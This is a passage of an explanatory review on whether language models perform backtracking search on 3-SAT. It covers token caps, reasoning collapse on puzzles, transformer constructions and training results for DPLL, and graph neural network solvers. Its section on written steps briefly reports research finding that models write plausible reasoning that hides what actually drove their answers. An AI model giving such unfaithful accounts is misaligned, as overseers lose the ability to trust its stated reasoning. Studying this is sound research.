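An attempt that stops at the 16,384-token limit shows only that the model would have written at least that much. If every attempt in a family stops there, as on the random unsatisfiable formulas, the token counts can't show whether the harder formulas would have taken longer. In the second run, when Verma counted capped attempts on random unsatisfiable formulas as if they had ended naturally at the limit, the correlation between tokens and conflicts was −0.51. Without those attempts, it was −0.02. He treats neither figure as a measurement of the true relation.

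In the first run, the provider flagged no attempts as capped, although some token counts had reached the limit. Verma therefore decided afterwards to treat any output of at least 95 per cent of the limit as capped, which applied to 45 of 171 attempts.

He excluded attempts that hit the cap or gave no label from the medians. In the first run, this removed 7 of 60 expanders and 12 of 60 ladders. If most of the missing attempts were long, both reported medians are too low, and the ladder median is off by more. The omissions are therefore unlikely to have created the first run's surprising result.

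Attempts that hit the token limit are a bigger problem for the second run. The expanders in that run caused between 183 and 11,579 conflicts, a 63-fold range. If tokens grew in proportion to conflicts and the easiest formula took 2,000 tokens, the hardest would take about 127,000, nearly four times the limit. The analysis would then drop the attempts that could have shown the relation. The results are evidence against a close link between tokens and conflicts among the attempts that finished, but a link might still appear with a much higher token limit.

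### Effort that falls when a puzzle is too hard

Even if a model's token count peaked near the crossover point, the model might not be behaving like a solver, because models also write less when they fail. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, including R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini, on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which moving a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third, takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

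Shojaee and colleagues found that models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the size at which accuracy fell to zero, even though most were far from their token limit. The decline was steepest for o3-mini and mildest for Claude. Such a model's token count peaks where it starts to cut its reasoning short, which need not be related to where the problem is hardest.

Accuracy past the peak helps to tell these cases apart. A solver needs less effort there because the formulas are easier, and its answers remain correct, whereas a model that has given up gets the puzzles wrong. In random 3-SAT, this check would need matched pairs or a machine-checkable proof, because a model that gives up at high α may still be scored as correct.

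The study was widely criticized, and Shojaee and colleagues answer the main objections in an appendix to a revised version. Critics argued that the Tower of Hanoi tests how much a model can write, because the list of moves becomes too long for its context. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the collapse begins at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves and fit easily. They nevertheless removed puzzles with more than twelve disks, along with versions of a river-crossing puzzle in which a three-person boat can't get six or more pairs across. Models already failed the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in eleven crossings.

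Another objection is that small random errors add up over a long list of moves. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first mistake comes early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. This doesn't refute the objection, because a one-in-40 chance of error on each move would also typically produce an early first mistake, and a model would complete all 255 moves only about once in 600 attempts. However, the same error rate would spoil more than half of all attempts with five disks, which take 31 moves, and Claude solved those almost perfectly. A constant error rate therefore doesn't explain the collapse. Removing the randomness from R1's output didn't prevent it either.

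The objection about long answers is weaker for 3-SAT, because a satisfying assignment for 75 variables is just 75 values, so only the search has to be long. A model that wrote less on harder formulas would be shortening its search or doing part of it without writing it down.

### Whether the written steps produce the answer

Any inference from traces and token counts assumes that the text is related to how the model reaches its answer. A model could settle on a label at once and then write a plausible search that leads to it. *The Tell-Tale Trace* reviews the evidence and does not treat traces as literal records. It cites Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 described models that left out factors that had influenced their answers and gave plausible reasons for conclusions they had reached in other ways. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues found that how much a model relies on its written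 reasoning varies with the task and the model's size. Verma cites a 2026 position paper in which Kambhampati and colleagues object to calling intermediate tokens reasoning traces at all.

The SAT experiments also give reason to doubt that a model's written reasoning produces its answer. Llama 3.3 failed on renamed versions of the pigeonhole formulas, which suggests that it recognised the originals by their layout. If so, any case analysis it wrote alongside the label did not produce the label.

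However, *The Tell-Tale Trace* cites work by Bogdan and colleagues in which certain steps strongly influenced much later reasoning. A model of this kind also does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can't do an arbitrarily long search before it starts to write. If a search takes thousands of dependent steps, some of the intermediate results have to pass through the text. This argument is weaker for ten variables, because the model might do much of the work while computing a few tokens.

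R1's mistakes also suggest that it was using what it had written. After it took back its value for x₆, it kept using the value of x₃ it had written earlier. There is no obvious reason why a separate, hidden search would make that error. The misreading of clause 18 likewise accounts for the wrong label, though a single failed trace can't show that R1 would have answered differently had it read the clause correctly.

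A researcher could test this by cutting the trace just after R1 misreads clause 18, replacing that sentence with a correct one, and letting R1 continue. Setting x₁ and x₆ to false would then satisfy every remaining clause, so R1 would have very little work left. If R1 went on to give a witness, and did so in many such cases, the written steps would be guiding its answers. If it still answered "unsatisfiable", the written search would have had little effect on its answer.

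## Transformers built or trained to solve 3-SAT

Complexity theorists have worked out what a language model can compute with and without written steps. Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) went further in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* and built a model that runs a backtracking search in written steps.

### One pass and many steps

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which send their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on all the tokens at once, so a transformer can do a great deal in parallel but only a limited number of operations one after another. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a circuit can reproduce a single pass without getting deeper as the input gets longer, although it may get wider. In 2024, Peng and colleagues showed that a single pass therefore can't solve 2-SAT for inputs of every length, unless a widely held conjecture about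 computing with little memory is false.

This result concerns inputs that grow without limit, so it implies little about formulas with ten variables. Checking one assignment takes two levels of logic, an "or" within each clause and an "and" across the clauses. A shallow circuit could check all 1,024 assignments in parallel and combine the results. The circuit's width doubles with each added variable, so the method is infeasible for 75 variables, but theory doesn't rule it out for the small formulas that Hazra and colleagues used.

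Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit on depth because each new token is added to the input for the next pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that with T steps a transformer can compute whatever a circuit of about T gates can. In the proof, each step computes one gate, after the gates whose outputs it uses. The theorem uses a separate set of weights for each input length, so it doesn't give a single model that handles every size.

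If the number of steps may grow polynomially with the input, this covers every problem that has a polynomial-time algorithm, including 2-SAT and Horn formulas. Nobody knows of polynomial-size circuits that solve 3-SAT, and most researchers doubt that they exist. Such a circuit would have to label every formula of a given length correctly, whereas any single formula can be labeled by a circuit that always outputs the right answer for it. As Hazra and colleagues point out, one can also infer little about average formulas from such worst-case results.

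The theory relates the number of steps to the length of the input, so it predicts a peak in output length in the hard region only if one also assumes that the model searches like a solver. Hazra and colleagues (2024) nevertheless took it to suggest that models should write more in that region. GPT-4 Turbo did write more there than on either side, but the other models showed no such increase. A backtracking solver would be expected to show a similar peak, but GPT-4 Turbo may have written less at high ratios because it gave up sooner.

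### A transformer that runs a backtracking search

Pan and colleagues prove that for any limits on n and m there is a transformer that correctly labels every 3-SAT formula within those limits. It has seven layers with five attention heads (the parts that combine information from different tokens), and its parameter count grows in proportion to n². The model follows DPLL by writing a guess and then the values that the guess implies. When it meets a conflict, it writes a backtracking token, and it continues until it can write the label.

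To choose the next token, the model has to know whether any clause has failed and whether any value is forced. Pan and colleagues represent each clause as a list of 2n zeros and ones, with a 1 for each literal in the clause. A second list has a 1 for every literal that is not yet false. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the number of literals in the clause that could still make it true:

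- If the count is 0 for any clause, there is a conflict.
- If the count is 1 and the remaining literal has no value yet, that literal must be true.

A similar count covers only the literals that are already true. The assignment satisfies the whole formula if this count is at least 1 for every clause.

Suppose a formula contains (¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ d), (¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ e) and (¬c ∨ ¬d ∨ ¬e), and the model has made a and c true. The first two clauses each have only one literal that isn't yet false, so d and e must be true. The third clause has two. Once the model has written that d and e are true, the third clause has none left, and the model has to backtrack.

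An attention head takes a weighted average over the preceding tokens. If the weights are extreme enough, nearly all of the average comes from the clause with the lowest count, which is enough to detect a conflict. Another head and the layer's feed-forward network collect the forced values. The transformer does all of this for every clause in one pass, whereas simulating a conventional computer step by step would need at least one token per step.

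The model needs at most n · 2^(n+1) steps. A complete search tree over n variables has 2^(n+1) − 1 nodes, so the bound allows about n tokens per node. The bound doesn't depend on the number of clauses, so this model's token count would be a much cleaner measure of search than R1's. Given this construction, a trace with no written clause checks is not evidence that the model skipped them.

### The compiled model and its test formulas

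Pan and colleagues then wrote the construction as a short program and built a tool, PARAT, that turns such programs into transformer weights. No training is involved. They compiled one model for formulas of up to 20 variables and 88 clauses and tested it on formulas of every size from 4 to 20 variables. For each size, they used 2,000 formulas of each of three types:

- marginal formulas, which come in matched pairs that differ in a single literal and have opposite labels
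- random formulas, drawn without pairing
- skewed formulas, in which some variables and signs are more common than others.

The compiled model labelled all 102,000 formulas correctly. It used at most 8n · 2^(0.08n) tokens on any formula with n variables, or about 485 for 20 variables, compared with a theoretical limit of about 42 million. Even the longest searches were short, given that a single complete assignment has 20 values. For 75 variables, the same expression gives 38,400 tokens, slightly more than R1's limit of 32,000. That is a long way to extrapolate from 20 variables, but it suggests that formulas of that size might already need about as many tokens as R1 allows.

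Pan and colleagues chose test formulas with α between 4.1 and 4.4 to keep models from guessing the label from α. These values are near the threshold for very large formulas but below the crossover point at every size tested. The range is still narrow enough that models can infer little about the label from α, and the marginal pairs remove most other surface cues.

The narrow range also prevents the experiment from showing a hardness peak. Pan and colleagues plot the number of steps against n, not α. Testing a wider range of α would be easy, since the compiled model already accepts ten-variable formulas with ratios up to 8.8. The theorem covers every formula within the size limits, so accuracy should stay at 100 per cent and any peak would have to appear in the number of steps.

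The construction depends on numerical precision. Attention never falls entirely on one clause, and the remainder introduces small errors that matter more in larger formulas. A scaling factor in the weights controls how sharply attention concentrates. On the marginal formulas, accuracy was perfect when this factor was at least 17.5. At lower values, the model made more mistakes on formulas with more variables.

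### Models trained on a solver's steps

A compiled model shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Pan and colleagues therefore trained small transformers, with 70 and 160 million parameters, on written search traces from a solver. Each training set had 500,000 formulas of one type, half satisfiable, with either 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 variables. The models learned to predict the solver's steps, not the formula's clauses.

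Pan and colleagues scored the label and used a program to check whether every step in the trace was a valid DPLL step. The results below are for marginal test formulas, regardless of which type of formula the model was trained on.

| Training formulas | Correct labels, 6–10 variables | Every step valid, 6–10 variables | Correct labels, 11–15 variables | Every step valid, 11–15 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
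| Marginal | 99.88% | 98.50% | 99.82% | 98.66% |
| Random | 99.99% | 97.33% | 99.89% | 97.57% |
| Skewed | 99.99% | 88.72% | 99.81% | 86.06% |

A model with 99.81 per cent accuracy on matched pairs must label both formulas correctly in at least 99.6 per cent of the pairs. A bias or a rule based on α could not come close to this. Models trained on one type of formula also did well on the others, with label accuracy of at least 99.1 per cent in every combination. Pan and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Honghua Zhang and others, in which transformers that answered in a single pass failed on logic puzzles that were no larger but came from a different distribution.

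Checking only the labels would miss most of the faulty traces from the models trained on skewed formulas. On marginal formulas with 11 to 15 variables, about 14 per cent of these models' traces contained an invalid step, but only 0.19 per cent of their labels were wrong. Since a fully valid trace always ends in the right label, nearly 99 per cent of the faulty traces must still have led to the right label. If the models had guessed the label at random after an invalid step, about 7 per cent of their labels would have been wrong. Most of the invalid steps were evidently harmless, or the models recovered from them.

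These models did badly on formulas with more variables than they had seen in training. Pan and colleagues describe the decline as drastic and conclude that the models had not learned a general method. They say this agrees with their theorem, in which a larger n requires a larger transformer. But the theorem describes only one way to build such a model and doesn't prove that every transformer has to grow with n. The compiled model also handles all sizes from 4 to 20 with a single set of weights, so training evidently did not find a solution that exists for a similar architecture.

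A constant error rate per step can't explain the decline. Judging by the compiled model's longest runs, a formula with 20 variables takes about twice as many steps as one with 11 to 15. If 98.66 per cent of traces were valid at the smaller size, a constant rate would leave about 97 per cent valid at 20 variables.

Input length is a more likely explanation. A ten-variable formula takes up to 176 tokens, and the compiled model never needed more than about 139 more to solve one. The clauses of a 20-variable formula alone take at least 328. If the training traces were about as long as the compiled model's, a model trained on 6 to 10 variables had never seen a text that long and might have failed even on a task simpler than search. Attempts that ran out of space before giving a label also counted as wrong, which can push accuracy well below one half.

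*Learning How to Cube* (2026), which uses a transformer to guide a solver, cites this work as having found significant limitations. That is fair for formulas larger than those the models were trained on. On the training sizes, the models carried out valid searches on nearly all formulas, and a program verified every step.

### Neural solvers across the threshold

Researchers have also trained graph neural networks, which don't write text. Such a network represents a formula as a graph whose links connect variables or literals to the clauses they occur in. It passes numerical messages along the links for many rounds and then produces an assignment. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026) compares two such networks, NeuroSAT and QuerySAT, with conventional programs. Its benchmark, RandCSPBench, has formulas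 with 16 to 256 variables and clause-to-variable ratios from 3.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.1, with 400 test formulas for each combination.

The task is to find a satisfying assignment. Skenderi and colleagues count a formula as satisfiable if at least one of the programs solved it, which makes 28,656 of the 42,000 test formulas satisfiable. For each program, they estimated an algorithmic threshold, the ratio below which it would solve most very large formulas.

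| Program | Satisfiable 3-SAT formulas solved | Algorithmic threshold |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.5% | 3.8 |
| QuerySAT | 92.4% | 4.1 |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8% | 4.1 |
| Focused Metropolis Search | 99.98% | 4.2 |

Both conventional programs in the table use local search. The better one works almost up to the satisfiability threshold of 4.267, while NeuroSAT fails on large formulas well below it. NeuroSAT did better when the number of rounds increased with n than when it was fixed at 32. Extra rounds in such a network are roughly comparable to extra written steps in a language model.

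The pooled percentages make performance near the threshold look better than it is. Most of the satisfiable formulas have low ratios, and those with α below 4.0 make up roughly two thirds of the total. A program that solved only these would still score about two thirds.

NeuroSAT's success rate falls as α rises, perhaps only partly because the search gets harder. Skenderi (2025), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Difficulties of Learning GNN-based SAT Solvers*, argues that the graph representing a formula develops bottlenecks as clauses are added. Messages from more and more distant parts of the formula then have to pass through the same few links, and the network can't keep all the information. When Skenderi rewired the test graphs to reduce the bottlenecks, the networks solved many more of the problems. But the links encode the formula, so rewiring may also have made the problems easier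 for any method. If this explanation is right, even a model that does no search can perform worse towards the threshold, because it represents densely connected formulas poorly.

Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) report in *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* that a newer network solves 95.6 per cent of the same 3-SAT formulas with about 65,000 parameters, compared with QuerySAT's 363,000. This is the best result for a neural method on the benchmark, but it is still below both conventional programs in the table. They pool the results for all ratios, so the score doesn't show how much of the improvement is near the threshold.

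The network is also combined with a fixed search procedure. After each phase, the procedure fixes some values and the network completes the rest. The procedure also tests every clause, picks a violated one at random, sets a free variable to satisfy it, and starts again when the fixed values conflict. A single run of the network without this procedure solved 83.6 per cent, about the same as NeuroSAT. With 64 randomly perturbed runs, from which the network picked the most promising, the figure was 90.9 per cent. Much of the gain therefore comes from repeated attempts and clause checks, not from the network alone.

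Skenderi and colleagues recommend also testing neural solvers on 4-SAT, because conventional programs can find solutions to random 3-SAT formulas quite close to the threshold but cannot do the same for 4-SAT. On 4-SAT, NeuroSAT solved 47.5 per cent of formulas, Salvatori and colleagues' network 72.9 per cent and Focused Metropolis Search 95.2 per cent. Finding solutions to 4-SAT formulas would also be a harder test for language models than the usual 3-SAT test.

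### When a solver does the search

A language model can leave the search to a SAT solver. When Hazra and colleagues had models only translate the restaurant puzzle into input for MiniSat, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy no longer dipped near the threshold. The other models improved less because their translations often broke the syntax the solver required.

The dip disappears because translation doesn't get harder near the threshold. Each guest's preferences become one clause, whatever the other guests want, so the work grows only with the number of clauses. If a model got one clause in a thousand wrong, about 10 per cent of its translations would contain a mistake at 110 clauses, and fewer at lower ratios. Some of these mistakes would not affect the answer. MiniSat's running time still peaks near the threshold, but it is negligible at ten variables.

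Even the translation was not very demanding. Hazra and colleagues note that their puzzles follow fixed templates, so a simple parser could have translated them. Ambiguous everyday language would be harder to translate, and the model would also have to recognise that the problem is a SAT problem.

A model with a code interpreter doesn't need MiniSat to solve a ten-variable problem, since a program of a few lines can try all 1,024 assignments. When Hazra and colleagues gave models plain lists of clauses, the models often proposed passing the task to an external solver. High accuracy from a system with access to code therefore shows that it can formulate the problem and write or call a program, but it doesn't show whether the model can search in its own text.

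### From possible search to learned search

Hazra and colleagues distinguish what a model has the capacity to compute from what it has learned. They cite Dziri and colleagues, who found in 2023 that models could memorise single operations from their training data but failed to combine them into correct chains of reasoning. They also cite Xiang and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that ordinary worked solutions are poor training material for search because they leave out the exploration and checking that led to the solution.

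Pan and colleagues trained their models on records of the whole search, including every wrong guess and every return to an earlier choice, and the models learned to search on formulas of the sizes they had seen. General language models learn mostly from text that leaves these steps out, though R1 may have acquired its backtracking through reinforcement learning. The transformer architecture does not rule out search, so whether a particular language model searches, and on formulas of what size, has to be tested.
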